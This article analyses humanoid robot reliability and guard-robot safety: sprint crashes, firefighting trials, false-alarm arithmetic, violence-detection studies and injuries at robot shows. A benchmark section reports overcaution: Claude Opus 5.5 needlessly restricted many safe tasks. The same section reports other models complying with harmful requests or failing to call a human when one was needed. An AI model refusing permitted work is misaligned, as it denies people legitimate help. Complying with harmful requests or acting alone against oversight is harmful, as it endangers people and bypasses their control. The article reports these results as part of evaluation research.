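Races and contests are useful evidence because the organisers set the time and place and nobody can reshoot a bad run. The World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 brought 2,056 robots to Beijing for 1,301 matches, according to Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026). A count of the falls and finishes in all those matches would be good data on reliability, but press reports mostly describe the records and the most spectacular crashes.

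Tiangong Ultra, a robot from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, won the 100-metre final in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. Several runners, including the champion, then crashed into a padded barrier. Sparks flew from some of them, and staff carried almost all the runners away on stretchers, as AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports. The champion succeeded by the rules of a sprint, but it would have failed if success had also required stopping safely.

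Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026) reports that other robots collapsed as soon as the starting pistol fired. Tang Jian is chief technology officer of the centre that built the robot that had just won. In his opinion, today's humanoids score 60 points out of 100, and the other 40 depend on stable control over long periods.

A sprinting Unitree robot had crashed during preparations for the Games. *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint* (Mullick, 2026) identifies it as an H1 that veered off the track near the finish, hit equipment and appeared to buckle at the waist. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes two crashes during practice runs. In one, a robot whose maker isn't named hit a padded wall, fell and threw sparks from its hip. In the other, Unitree's "Superman" robot couldn't slow down in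 time, hit an electrical box and fell over. Both articles report that a Unitree robot crashed after running fast, but the model is uncertain because Mullick's account shares details with both of the crashes Landymore describes.

Robots have also lost parts in public before. At the first Games, in 2025, one robot's head came off during the 1,500-metre race and another fell and lost an arm, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Several robots didn't finish, and some never left the starting line.

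Robot half-marathons in Beijing show how quickly results can improve. In 2025, most robots failed to finish, and the winner took 2 hours and 40 minutes. In April 2026, the field grew from 20 teams to more than 100, and several autonomous robots beat the human runners despite minor crashes, as Open Magazine's *Robots Leave Humans in the Dust in Beijing Half-Marathon Shocker* reports. A remotely controlled robot from Honor crossed the line first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. An autonomous robot from the same company won under the race's weighted scoring rules, according to Michigan Public's *A humanoid robot sprints past the human half-marathon world record* (2026). Because these times come from the best robots, the share of all starters that finished without help would better measure reliability.

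The closest public test to the H2-X's advertised rescue work took place at a Beijing fire brigade on 16 August. Each robot had 30 minutes to identify two mock hazardous substances, close three valves and put out a fire with an extinguisher (Sun, 2026, *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG*). Only three of the 12 teams that competed that day completed the mission, according to eWeek's *23 Humanoid Robot Teams Test Firefighting Skills* (2026). That is 25 percent, but with so few teams the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 57 percent.

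Most robots identified the substances fairly easily, but the later tasks were much harder. Beijing Daily's *机器人关阀门扑明火* (2026) reports that one robot repeatedly failed to grasp the extinguisher and finally knocked it over. AgiBot's team finished after adding a part to its robot's wrist that let it hook the heavy extinguisher instead of gripping it. That was sensible for a known task, but a robot at a real fire might need to use a tool its builders hadn't prepared it for.

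Finishing the mission didn't prove that a robot was autonomous. Teams could choose remote control, but they could then earn at most half the points, according to Beijing Daily. Some operators wore virtual-reality headsets and used onboard cameras to guide their robots during the tasks, as IT之家's *第二届世界人形机器人运动会模拟消防救援比赛* (2026) describes.

The robots also benefited from being allowed to retry. A robot from UniX AI, one of the three finishers, needed two tries to line up its hand with the extinguisher, and its engineers had allowed for three. If each try has a 50 percent chance of success, the chance of succeeding within three tries is 87.5 percent. Retrying works as long as a failed try does no harm, but a robot that loses a leg can't simply try again.

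### Success rates at work

Robots are most reliable where engineers can control the surroundings. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) uses interviews with roboticists to estimate that commercial warehouse robots succeed over 99 percent of the time, and possibly 99.9. But these are mostly fixed arms and other specialised machines that handle items in a prepared space. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims a 99 percent success rate for humanoids that insert connectors into battery packs. At that rate, a robot that makes 1,000 connections a day would fail about ten times a day.

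Figure filmed one of its humanoids sorting parcels for an hour without cuts. The robot handled over 95 percent correctly, at about a quarter of an average worker's speed. An hour of uncut footage is much better evidence than a short edited video because viewers can count the failures, though the company still chooses which hour to publish.

Homes vary more than factories. In September 2026, Figure reported that its robots were tested on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, and finished the whole task in 56 percent of trials. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that without Figure's data on human behaviour, the AI model's success rate was only 9 percent.

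Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully succeeds one time in ten on the hardest tasks of RoboDojo-RC, a test with real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing. On five older robot benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months. Playground projects that if the pace since September holds for another year, the best system will finish about nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks.

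| Task | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking and unloading | Commercial warehouses, mostly specialised robots | over 99%, according to roboticists |
| Inserting connectors | CATL battery factory, humanoids | 99%, according to CATL |
| Sorting parcels | One-hour uncut demonstration, humanoid | over 95% |
| Household tasks | 30 unfamiliar homes, humanoids | 56%, according to Figure |
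| Simulated firefighting | Real fire brigade, some robots remotely controlled | 3 of 12 teams |
| Hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks | Real robots controlled by a language model | about 10% |

These tasks differ too much to rank the robots against one another. None of the rates is for an H2-X.

### The 12.4 percent attributed to Elon Musk

A much lower number, 12.4 percent, circulated shortly before the H2-X launch. RFID世界网's *马斯克：机器人成功率仅12.4%* (2026) describes it as the success rate of humanoids doing everyday tasks in real homes and credits it to Stanford's AI Index, although the headline attributes it to Elon Musk. Musk had spoken by video link at a gathering in Tesla's Austin factory on 10 October and criticised robot demonstrations as mostly choreographed.

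Stanford HAI does give the figure, but as the share of tasks that the best team fully completed in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated homes. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, the same team scored about 26 percent.

RFID世界网 contrasts the 12.4 percent with an 89.4 percent success rate that it attributes to humanoids in laboratories. The 89.4 percent also comes from a simulation, in which different software performed 18 short tasks such as picking up and stacking objects. The gap between the two numbers therefore doesn't measure how much performance drops when a robot moves from a laboratory to a home, and neither number applies to a humanoid doing flips.

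### Marketing ahead of the product, or a normal failure?

Bianews reported that Unitree promoted the H2-X as a tough rescue robot, and a rescue robot will sometimes fall on rubble, stairs or wet ground. In Hangzhou, the H2-X lost a leg when it fell on a mat, with nobody attacking it. The broken leg hurts the marketing more than the failed flip does, because a guard doesn't need to do flips but does need to survive a fall. One break isn't enough to estimate how often an H2-X breaks when it falls. But Unitree had published no count of falls survived, so buyers had little evidence of toughness beyond an edited film.

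The accident can be seen as normal because the H2-X had no price or sales date, and developers expect machines at this stage to fail. Guo Yijie, who leads development of Tiangong Ultra, said that falling is normal in competition and that his team trains its robots to get up again (Zhang and Chen, 2026, *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*). Gao Naixiang, an engineer at Unitree, told Yicai Global that the Games were valuable partly because they exposed weaknesses that engineers could then fix. Unitree also risked a live flip, when a company interested only in flattering footage would have shown the video again.

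Other companies have had similar accidents, including one during a task far easier than a side flip. In December 2025, Tesla's Optimus fell backwards while handing out water bottles at an event in Miami called "Autonomy Visualized" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

The fall was probably a normal failure for a prototype. The launch is harder to excuse that way, because Unitree presented the H2-X as a guardian. Yicai reported that when Unitree unveiled "Superman" in August, the company said it had spent just over three months on the robot and still had many improvements to make. The reported notes in the H2-X video mention props and a safe distance, but not unfinished work. Unitree therefore claimed more in its marketing than its published evidence supported, even if the robot later proves reliable.

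## What a robot would have to do to guard someone

A robot that never fell over would still be a long way from a guard. To protect someone, it would have to do six things, often within a few seconds:

1. Notice the people nearby and what they are holding.
2. Judge what they intend.
3. Decide whether to act.
4. Choose how much force to use.
5. Carry out the action.
6. Stop when the threat ends.

The H2-X video clearly shows only the fifth step. A script or an operator could have taken care of the rest.

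The chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of steps. If a robot gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all six right about 74 percent of the time (0.95^6). At 99 percent per step, it gets all six right about 94 percent of the time.

### The knife scene, step by step

Suppose a robot had to protect the seated woman in the video alone, from a real man with a knife.

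Finding the man is easy, since ordinary software can pick people out of a camera image many times a second, but the knife is harder to see. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide that covers 90 degrees, a 20 cm blade five metres away is about 38 pixels long when seen from the side. If the blade is 3 cm wide and points at the camera, it spans only about 6 pixels.

A knife alone is weak evidence of intent to harm, because people use knives to cook, eat and open parcels. The robot would have to consider how fast the man is walking, how he holds the knife, what he is saying and how the woman reacts. An argument between them a minute earlier would matter too, so the robot would need some memory of the scene.

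The robot has little time to decide. A man four metres away reaches the woman in about 2.7 seconds at a brisk walk of 1.5 metres per second, or in 0.8 seconds at a run of 5 metres per second. The robot may have to act before it can be sure he is attacking. Stepping between them, as the H2-X does, is a sensible first move because it protects the woman if he is attacking and usually does little harm if he isn't.

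A robot built like the H2 could injure the man more easily than it could hold him by the wrist. Its leg joints can produce three times as much torque as its arm joints, and the standard model has no jointed hands. *China's Unitree 1.8m humanoid robot knocks out rival bot in boxing bout* (Ngo, 2025) describes a sparring video in which a single knee strike by an H2 lifted a 35 kg G1 off the ground. An H2 arm at its peak payload of 15 kg exerts only about 150 newtons, and many adults can pull harder than that.

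If the man dodges or switches hands while the robot is moving, the robot has to adjust without losing its balance. Controllers for kicks and flips usually work without camera images, and Unitree's system takes several seconds to create a new movement. A fall would also be dangerous, because a robot as heavy as the H2, about 70 kg, could land on the woman.

Once the man drops the knife and backs away, another blow would be an assault. The robot has to recognise that he has given up, but keep watching in case he picks the knife up again. It also can't call off some moves partway through. Once it has jumped into a flying kick, it can still pull in its leg, but its momentum carries it forward until it lands.

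### A toy knife and a wrestling match

On camera, a laughing five-year-old running towards the woman with a plastic knife would look much like the attack, because in both cases a person carrying a knife-shaped object is moving quickly towards someone in a chair. Two friends wrestling on a lawn are a different problem, because their grips and throws may be the same as in a real fight.

| Step | Child with a toy knife | Two friends wrestling |
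|---|---|---|
| Notice | A small person, running, with something shaped like a knife | Two bodies that partly hide each other |
| Judge intent | Laughter, the mother's calm face, a blade that bends | Laughter, pauses, letting go when the other person taps |
| Decide | Leave them alone, or alert the mother if the knife could be real | Leave them alone, or ask whether everything is all right |
| Choose force | None | None while it is a game |
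| Carry out | Keep out of the child's path | Speak from a distance |
| Stop | Stop warning once the mother has the knife | Stop asking once both say they are fine |

Even the video's sensible first move could hurt the child, who might run into the robot's legs. The robot still could not safely ignore all children, because a child can pick up a real kitchen knife. The danger would then be mainly to the child, and the robot should call an adult.

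A wrestling match between friends can turn into a fight within a second if one wants to stop and the other doesn't let go. From a distance, even a person may not be able to tell the difference. A robot guard would therefore need "unsure" as a possible answer, and something harmless to do in that case.

### Why almost every alarm would be false

Attacks are so rare that even a very good detector would usually be wrong when it raised an alarm. Suppose that one encounter in 100,000 is an attack. The robot detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in one harmless encounter in 1,000. In ten million encounters:

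- There are 100 attacks, and the robot detects 99 of them.
- There are 9,999,900 harmless encounters, and the robot raises about 10,000 false alarms.

share of alarms that are false = 10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 99) ≈ 99%

A guard robot that correctly ignored 99.9 percent of harmless people would still raise mostly false alarms if harmless encounters outnumbered attacks by about 100,000 to one. This is called the **base-rate problem**. In a lobby with 1,000 encounters a day, the robot would raise about one false alarm a day and face a real attack about once every 100 days.

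Detecting the last 1 percent of attacks would hardly change the result, but fewer false alarms would:

| False alarms among harmless encounters | False alarms in ten million encounters | Share of all alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 9% |

The share of alarms that are right also depends on how common attacks are in the robot's setting. A bodyguard whose client has violent enemies might face one attack in every 1,000 encounters. At that rate, the original robot's alarms would be right about half the time.

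For a guard, the key question is what to do with an alarm that has a 1 percent chance of being real. Acting is worthwhile only if:

chance of an attack × harm prevented > chance of a mistake × harm caused

With these numbers, the harm prevented would have to be about 100 times as great as the harm caused. Asking "Can I help you?" or calling a human guard easily passes this test, but a knee strike that could break someone's ribs fails it unless the robot first gathers much more evidence. On these assumptions, a robot should not use force based on a single alarm.

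A human check would help a great deal. If a person dismissed 99 percent of the false alarms and confirmed 99 percent of the real ones, 100 false alarms and 98 real ones would remain, so about half of the confirmed alarms would still be false. The result could be worse in practice, because a person looking at the same blurred image as the software may make the same mistake.

A false alarm at a school in Maryland shows what can go wrong even after people have checked an alert. On 20 October 2025, software from the company Omnilert, which searches camera footage for guns, flagged a student's crisp packet at Kenwood High School. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's staff review such alerts before passing them to school security, which decides whether to involve the police. *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (Tsui and Sottile) reports that school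 safety officials quickly determined that there was no weapon. Police officers still came, and the student, Taki Allen, told The Banner that they pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. A lawsuit filed in November 2026 alleges that the officers held four teenagers at gunpoint although the alert had already been cancelled.

The reviewers had corrected the software's mistake, but that didn't prevent the use of force. A robot guard would need to receive a cancellation immediately and stop in the middle of a movement.

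Large systems can also produce many false alarms, even if each camera rarely causes one. The school district connected the software to more than 7,000 cameras. If each camera caused one false alarm a year, the district would get about 19 a day.

In another case, Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania had agreed to help train a different detector, Wi-AI, but switched it off because the detector kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). But Carder (2026) reports in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* that one district's system identified six real firearms. Many false alarms may be acceptable if the system finds six guns and somebody calmly checks each alarm before anyone acts on it.

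### What AI models can recognise

Researchers have measured parts of the first three steps, mostly with recorded or artificial scenes. Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026) report some of the best results on detecting violence in *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* They tested AI systems on 799 clips, 499 of them violent, and asked whether a security operator would need to look at each one. A model that received both picture and sound reached an F1 score of 0.968 out of 1. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of violent clips found.

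That score means about 32 wrong answers in 799. If half of them were false alarms, the model wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the harmless clips, fifty times the rate in the lobby example. The rate could be lower in an ordinary lobby, because the dataset's harmless clips were chosen to have backgrounds similar to those of the violent ones. But the model could watch each clip to the end, while a guard has to decide before the attack is over.

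In the study, one version of the software raised false alarms on 13 harmless clips that a simpler version got right. It looked up pieces of evidence one at a time, while the simpler version processed them all at once. In eight of the clips, it was misled by false detections of objects, including pistols and a rocket launcher. The simpler version received the same detections together with descriptions of the scene that made them implausible. A robot that reacts to a knife-shaped object without considering the rest of the room could make the same mistake.

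The definition of a threat also affects how much speech software marks as threatening. When Mokhtari and colleagues counted giving orders as a threat, their software marked 715 lines, many of them ordinary commands. When they counted only threats of violence, it marked 129.

Microphones would help a robot guard. The two people who reviewed samples of the footage relied on sound or speech in 86 and 94 percent of the clips they judged worth an operator's attention. But at its stricter setting, the study's sound-recognition software detected a violence-related noise in only 25 percent of the fight segments where a person had relied on sound, compared with 76 percent for shootings. It was poor at recognising blows and cries, the sounds most useful for telling a fight from a game.

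A violence detector can also score well without recognizing violence. Ganesh (2026), in *What Do Interaction Representations Actually Measure?*, gave detectors only the part of each violent video before the violence began. The detectors kept between 39 and 91 percent of their advantage over guessing. Some may have picked up on clues such as title cards and website watermarks, which appeared in violent videos but not in the ordinary surveillance footage. Part of the study used the same collection of clips as Mokhtari and colleagues, who didn't train their models on it, so learned watermarks are a smaller concern in their results.

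Ganesh says the main difficulty is telling violence from harmless close contact, such as an embrace. Tracking people's positions and movements was not enough to do this, and adding details of their body poses did not clearly help. This suggests that a robot watching the wrestling friends would need to understand the wider scene as well as the holds.

The setting can also change the results. *Frugal Federated Learning for Violence Detection* (2025) found that ready-made AI models recognised violence well in one collection of clips but less well in another. A buyer would therefore have to test a guard robot in the building where it will work. A robot might also miss attacks if it used models that interpret both images and text. In *Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection* (2025), such models tended to answer "normal" when they were uncertain.

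Weapon detectors have a similar problem with test data. The one in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) found 90.2 percent of the weapons in 2,191 images, and 94.3 percent of its detections were correct. But about 80 percent of the test images contained a weapon. In a lobby where almost nobody is armed, a much larger share of its detections would be false.

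Recognising danger is only useful if the robot responds well. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal and Kalashnikov, 2025) presents a test based on real injury reports. It covers common-sense facts, such as that a child shouldn't be handed hot coffee. A newer test in *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the decisions a guard makes. Its 1,632 tasks show a robot in a home, workplace or public place, and the AI model must choose whether to go ahead, refuse, ask a question, take precautions, recover from a failure on its own or call a human. To get full marks, it must choose the right response, explain the risk and propose a workable action.

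Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but its decisions were often wrong or incomplete:

| Result for Claude Opus 5.5 | Single images | Image sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Decision fully correct | 56.1% | 61.5% |
| Safe tasks it restricted unnecessarily | 49.2% | 42.1% |
| Cases needing a safety measure in which it simply went ahead | 4.6% | 3.4% |

Human experts were much better than the models at choosing the type of response. When three experts labelled a sample without seeing the reference answers, their majority vote matched the reference for 94.0 percent of the single images and 91.7 percent of the sequences. The best models scored about 73 percent on both.

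Claude Opus 5.5's errors were mostly on the cautious side. In a household robot, that means unnecessary pauses and questions, but in a guard it could be dangerous, because a model that identifies too many risks might also mistake harmless people for attackers. The test doesn't show whether it would, since it covers mainly spills, sharp objects, electrical equipment and harmful requests.

Calling a human at the right time is especially important for a guard. Claude Opus 5.5 handed over to a human in 22.2 percent of the failures it could have dealt with alone, which would be tolerable in a lobby. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from China, made the opposite mistake, opting to recover alone in 84.9 percent of the cases that needed a human.

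Some models designed for robots performed much worse. RoboBrain2.0-7B agreed to 83.5 percent of the harmful requests in the image sequences. Memory also mattered, as it would in the knife scene. When Cui and colleagues removed the earlier images from each sequence, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made fully correct decisions 43.1 percent of the time, down from 57.4 percent. All the scenes were AI-generated video because staging real accidents would have been unsafe or impractical. Results with physical robots could differ.

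### Security robots in service

The security robots that already work in public leave the use of force to people. Some of the best-documented examples are the 15 robots that began directing traffic in Hangzhou, Unitree's home city, on 1 May 2026. The robot, called T2 and built by the local company SUPCON Information, is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kg and moves on wheels. It has no gun and no power of arrest, according to *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

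The T2 uses cameras and radar to spot riders without helmets, vehicles over the stop line and pedestrians who cross on red, and politely asks them to correct the mistake. If someone ignores three reminders, the robot sends a record to a police centre, according to People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026). Human officers still handle enforcement, according to Popa's *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (2026). SUPCON says the robots move between preset positions without remote control, while police monitor them from a central platform.

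The company says the robots had issued more than 170,000 warnings by August and helped reduce monthly cases of riding without a helmet and crossing the stop line by over 40 percent. Reuters could not verify these figures, and the Hangzhou traffic police did not respond to its questions. The reported drop would be more convincing with a comparison to similar intersections without robots.

People's Daily reported just over 25,000 warnings by late June, or about 450 a day. To reach 170,000 by 20 August, the robots would have had to issue about 2,600 a day after that. That increase is hard to reconcile with a large drop in violations, unless the robots worked more hours or became better at spotting violations, or the company changed how it counted.

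SUPCON says its robots recognise violations with over 95 percent accuracy. An error rate of 5 percent would mean that 8,500 of the 170,000 warnings were wrong. That is acceptable when the robot only reminds someone to wear a helmet, but it would be intolerable if the robot kicked them.

SUPCON says nearly 50 of its robots work in about eight Chinese cities, and it expects almost 200 by the end of the year. Hangxing No. 2, which has a more human shape, patrolled at the Hangzhou Marathon on 1 November. It is based on a 1.78-metre humanoid from the Chinese company DEEP Robotics. According to *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026), it monitored intersections, followed preset routes, warned people and answered questions. It was meant to cover places that fixed cameras couldn't see. Neither DEEP Robotics nor the organisers published a measured effect on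 safety, and none of the robot's reported tasks involved force.

Some American schools are trying drones. *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting* (Von Quednow, 2026) describes small drones that can break through windows and are supposed to disorient and incapacitate a shooter in about a minute. They launch remotely in an emergency, when the threat is usually much clearer than it is in a lobby. They don't have to patrol a corridor all day and work out which of a thousand students is dangerous.

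### Arguments for and against humanoid guards

The H2-X launch prompted a debate about whether robots should guard people. The comments Global Times selected from X and the Chinese platform Weibo were mostly enthusiastic, but a newspaper's selection can't show how common each opinion was.

Supporters can argue that a robot can stand in front of a knife so that no human guard has to. A human guard who fears being stabbed may also strike early, while a robot, which has no life to defend, could take a few blows and wait for better evidence. Doubters can reply that the person being guarded may not have time to wait, and that a robot whose leg comes off in a fall would give little protection. Still, a robot that only delays an attacker for half a minute could give people time to escape.

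A robot guard can look behind a corner, go to a door or stay with an injured person until help arrives. That is a better argument for using one than long shifts, because the H2-X's eight hours apply only to standing, and a fixed camera can also watch all night for far less money. Long shifts are still part of the appeal. Cao Hui, who leads SUPCON's work on the traffic robots, said of the T2, "It doesn't get tired," and one commenter quoted by Global Times hoped that a single humanoid would one day be enough to watch the house.

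The case for rescue is stronger, because it avoids the hardest step. Somebody trapped under a car needs help whatever their intentions are, and the rescuer doesn't have to hurt anyone. The Weibo user Wangxiumeihui called this use "very practical". But it is still unclear how much the H2-X really lifted, and a firefighter with a hydraulic jack can raise a car more reliably. A humanoid would be most useful where sending a firefighter is too dangerous, such as in a building that might collapse.

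The main objection is that Unitree has not explained how the robot would recognise when to intervene. Landymore, who raised it, also asked whether owners should expect the robot to break into kung fu when they feel threatened. On X, Darius Dawid called the robot's endurance impressive but argued that autonomy, safety and reliability would determine the future of humanoids. Dawid also asked to see what the robot could do in the real world.

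Supporters can fairly respond that people misjudge threats too. In Maryland, software raised the alarm, but human officers handcuffed the student. A fair comparison would need error rates for human guards and robots in the same situations, which the studies above don't provide. An operator could also decide when a robot uses force. That would help in a slow confrontation, but in the knife scene the operator would have one to three seconds to understand the situation and respond.

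Robot guards could also be misused. A robot that can fight off an attacker can also attack someone for its owner or for a hacker. A Weibo user named Lu Xixin saw robot guards as a natural development, but said the key was control technology that makes them "do good, not harm". Unitree asks customers to use its robots in a friendly manner, but this request doesn't prevent misuse.

Manufacturers could do more, such as leaving strikes out of a guard's software, limiting its speed near people and recording every command. Getting a robot to refuse harmful orders may be one of the easier problems, since the leading commercial models in the test by Cui and colleagues agreed to at most 2.5 percent of harmful requests. But a buyer who can replace the robot's software can also remove its ability to refuse, and Unitree already sells a version of the H2 that customers can program.

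Cost is harder to assess because the H2-X has no price. The standard H2 costs 29,900 dollars, or about 1.14 dollars an hour over three years of round-the-clock use, well below a human guard's wage in a rich country. This excludes repairs, spare batteries, insurance and above all supervision, which would cancel out the savings in wages if each robot needed one person to watch it continuously.

Supporters would therefore want one person to look after many robots. That could work if the robots only observe, speak and call for help. This fits the view of Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who told Zhang that robots are valuable for extending what people can do, not for replacing them. If each robot had 1,000 encounters a day and the false-alarm rate from the lobby example, ten robots would raise about ten false alarms a day, which one person could easily check.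 If the robots used force without waiting for that person, they could hurt about ten innocent people a day.

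## Injuries, safety rules and responsibility

A robot can also hurt the person it is rescuing. The H2-X knocks the child-sized dummy out of the car's path and onto the pavement, and Landymore thinks a real child would suffer brain damage as a result. A few assumptions are enough to estimate how hard the robot hits and what would injure the child.

### The collision with the child

Suppose the robot weighs 70 kg, like the standard H2, and hits a 20 kg child at 3 metres per second. Many five- and six-year-olds weigh about that much. A collision doesn't change the total momentum (mass times speed), so if the two move off together:

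child's speed = (70 × 3) ÷ (70 + 20) ≈ 2.3 m/s

A child who bounces off the robot goes faster. The speed would be 4.7 m/s if the collision lost no energy, but bodies and padding absorb energy, so about 3 m/s is more realistic. The results barely change if the robot weighs 65 kg, the figure CCTV reported for the H2-X.

The car might have hit the child more gently than the robot did. A 1,400 kg car would push a child along at almost the car's own speed, so a car moving slower than about 8.5 km/h would give the child less speed than the robot would. Knocking the child away can still be the right choice, because even a slow car can crush someone under its wheels.

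The force on the child depends on how long the push lasts. If the robot's arms or padding give way during the impact, the child speeds up more gradually:

average force = child's mass × child's speed ÷ duration of the push

| How far the arms or padding give way | Duration | Average force | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 0.02 s | 2,300 N | 12 g |
| 7.5 cm | 0.05 s | 930 N | 4.8 g |
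| 45 cm | 0.3 s | 160 N | 0.8 g |

US crash-test rules limit chest acceleration in a dummy of a six-year-old to 60 g (60 times that of gravity), apart from very brief peaks, so even the hardest push in the table stays far below the level linked to serious chest injuries in cars. The limits for robots that work beside people are much stricter. ISO/TS 15066, a specification from the International Organization for Standardization, allows 280 newtons in a brief impact on the chest and 220 on the abdomen. Adults begin to feel pain at roughly these limits, and the push with 7.5 cm of give is more than three times the chest limit. It would hurt, and a hard elbow or metal edge could do more harm by concentrating the force on a small area.

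The pavement is probably more dangerous than the push. Safety engineers estimate the risk with the head injury criterion (HIC), which combines how sharply the head slows down with how long this takes. If the deceleration is constant:

HIC = (deceleration in g)^2.5 × duration in seconds

The US HIC limit for a crash-test dummy representing a six-year-old is 700, and European playground rules require surfaces that keep HIC at or below 1,000. A head that drops one metre lands at 4.4 m/s. If it stops within 1 cm, the HIC is about 450. If it stops within 5 mm, which is plausible on concrete, the HIC is nearly 1,300. On a rubber surface that compresses by 5 cm, the HIC is about 40.

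Landymore's warning is therefore reasonable, though brain damage is possible rather than certain. Children often fall and usually protect their heads with their arms, but a child thrown sideways by a robot has less chance of doing so. A safer rescue would be more like the last row of the force table, with the robot catching the child in yielding arms and holding on. That would be difficult without jointed hands, and the robot would also have to avoid landing on the child.

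### Injuries at public shows

Humanoids have injured children, mostly at shows where the robots performed rehearsed moves close to the audience. In the worst documented case involving a Unitree robot, the robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten visit to the science museum in Xiangyang, in central China, on 12 November 2025. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026). The museum told the press that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made a mistake with the controls.

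A museum manager said the operator was still in training. The girl's family repeatedly asked for proof of the operator's qualifications and training but received none. Anda Chuangzhan, the company that ran the museum's robot shows, confirmed that Unitree had made the robot.

The accident became widely known only nine months later. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿* (2026) that, according to local officials, the robot had been rehearsing a show not yet open to the public. That raises the question of why a kindergarten group could stand within reach of its leg. By 27 August 2026 Anda Chuangzhan had settled with the family for an undisclosed sum, and officials said the parents were satisfied. The museum promised to review its safety risks. The museum's Unitree robot was still performing that month, usually dances and simple gestures.

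A second child fared better. On 1 June 2026, a humanoid in a clown wig hit a boy in the abdomen while doing a spinning kick at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang. *Incident 1536*, in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, identifies the robot as probably a Unitree G1, notes that there were no clear barriers and gives no established cause. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) calls it a G1 without qualification.

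The boy doubled over in pain but was not seriously hurt. His mother complained that staff were slow to respond, according to The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026). TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that his parents later went to the police and that critics faulted the park for not apologising.

The robot may have performed a rehearsed kick, probably without using its cameras, while the boy was standing too close. This explanation is simpler than the claim that the robot went "rogue", which appears in the title of a Reddit post included in Prada's article.

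Other humanoids have hurt people in similar ways, though reports often leave out the maker:

| Date and place | What happened | Reported injury | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Xiangyang, museum | Kick to a girl's face in rehearsal | Four teeth lost, three stitches | Unitree |
| February 2026, Chengdu, shopping centre | Robot left its planned path and knocked over an elderly person | Bruising | Not named |
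| March 2026, Linyi, shopping centre | Leg hit a boy who had climbed over the safety line | Not specified | Not named |
| March 2026, Shaanxi, shopping centre | Arm of a dancing robot hit a child's face | Not specified | Not named |
| June 2026, Urumqi, amusement park | Spinning kick to a boy's abdomen | Pain, no serious injury | Probably Unitree |

中国新闻周刊 describes the Chengdu accident. 第一财经's *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026), an article on who is responsible for safety at robot shows, provides the details from Linyi. The Shaanxi case is the least certain because its source, the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), is an AI-generated summary. Landymore mentions a video of a G1 hitting someone in the nose.

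Nobody has published how many shows took place, so an injury rate can't be calculated from the five accidents. The number of shows is probably large and growing. 第一财经 reports that the research firm iiMedia expected China's robot rental market to grow from about one billion yuan in 2025 to more than ten billion in 2026, and that by April about 153,000 Chinese companies had some connection to the business. A former rental operator told the newspaper that a fast learner can handle a common model after an hour or two and needs no licence.

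Before the Linyi accident, staff had put up a safety line and repeatedly told people to keep back, but children climbed over it. Zhou Di, an engineer on a national panel of technology experts, told 第一财经 that organisers can't rely on robots to detect people either, because crowds block their sensors and children run about unpredictably. Many shows also leave the robot at full strength for effect. Zhou wants solid barriers around any robot that kicks or swings its arms, and mandatory limits on its torque and range of movement.

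These precautions matter more for an H2-X than for a G1 because the H2-X weighs about twice as much. If its leg is also twice as heavy, a kick at the same speed would carry twice the energy.

### Keeping two to three metres away

Unitree had already warned users to keep their distance before the H2-X video advised staying two to three metres away. In *Two-Legged Robots Are Getting Better at Running*, Carroll quotes an earlier warning in which the company calls its humanoid "extremely powerful" and asks users to keep "a sufficient safe distance".

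For a robot doing stunts, two metres is close to the minimum. If a robot 1.8 metres tall topples stiffly, its head lands about 1.8 metres from its feet. A moving robot also needs space to stop when someone walks towards it. Safety engineers calculate this distance roughly as follows:

distance = (person's speed + robot's speed) × reaction time + person's speed × stopping time + robot's stopping distance

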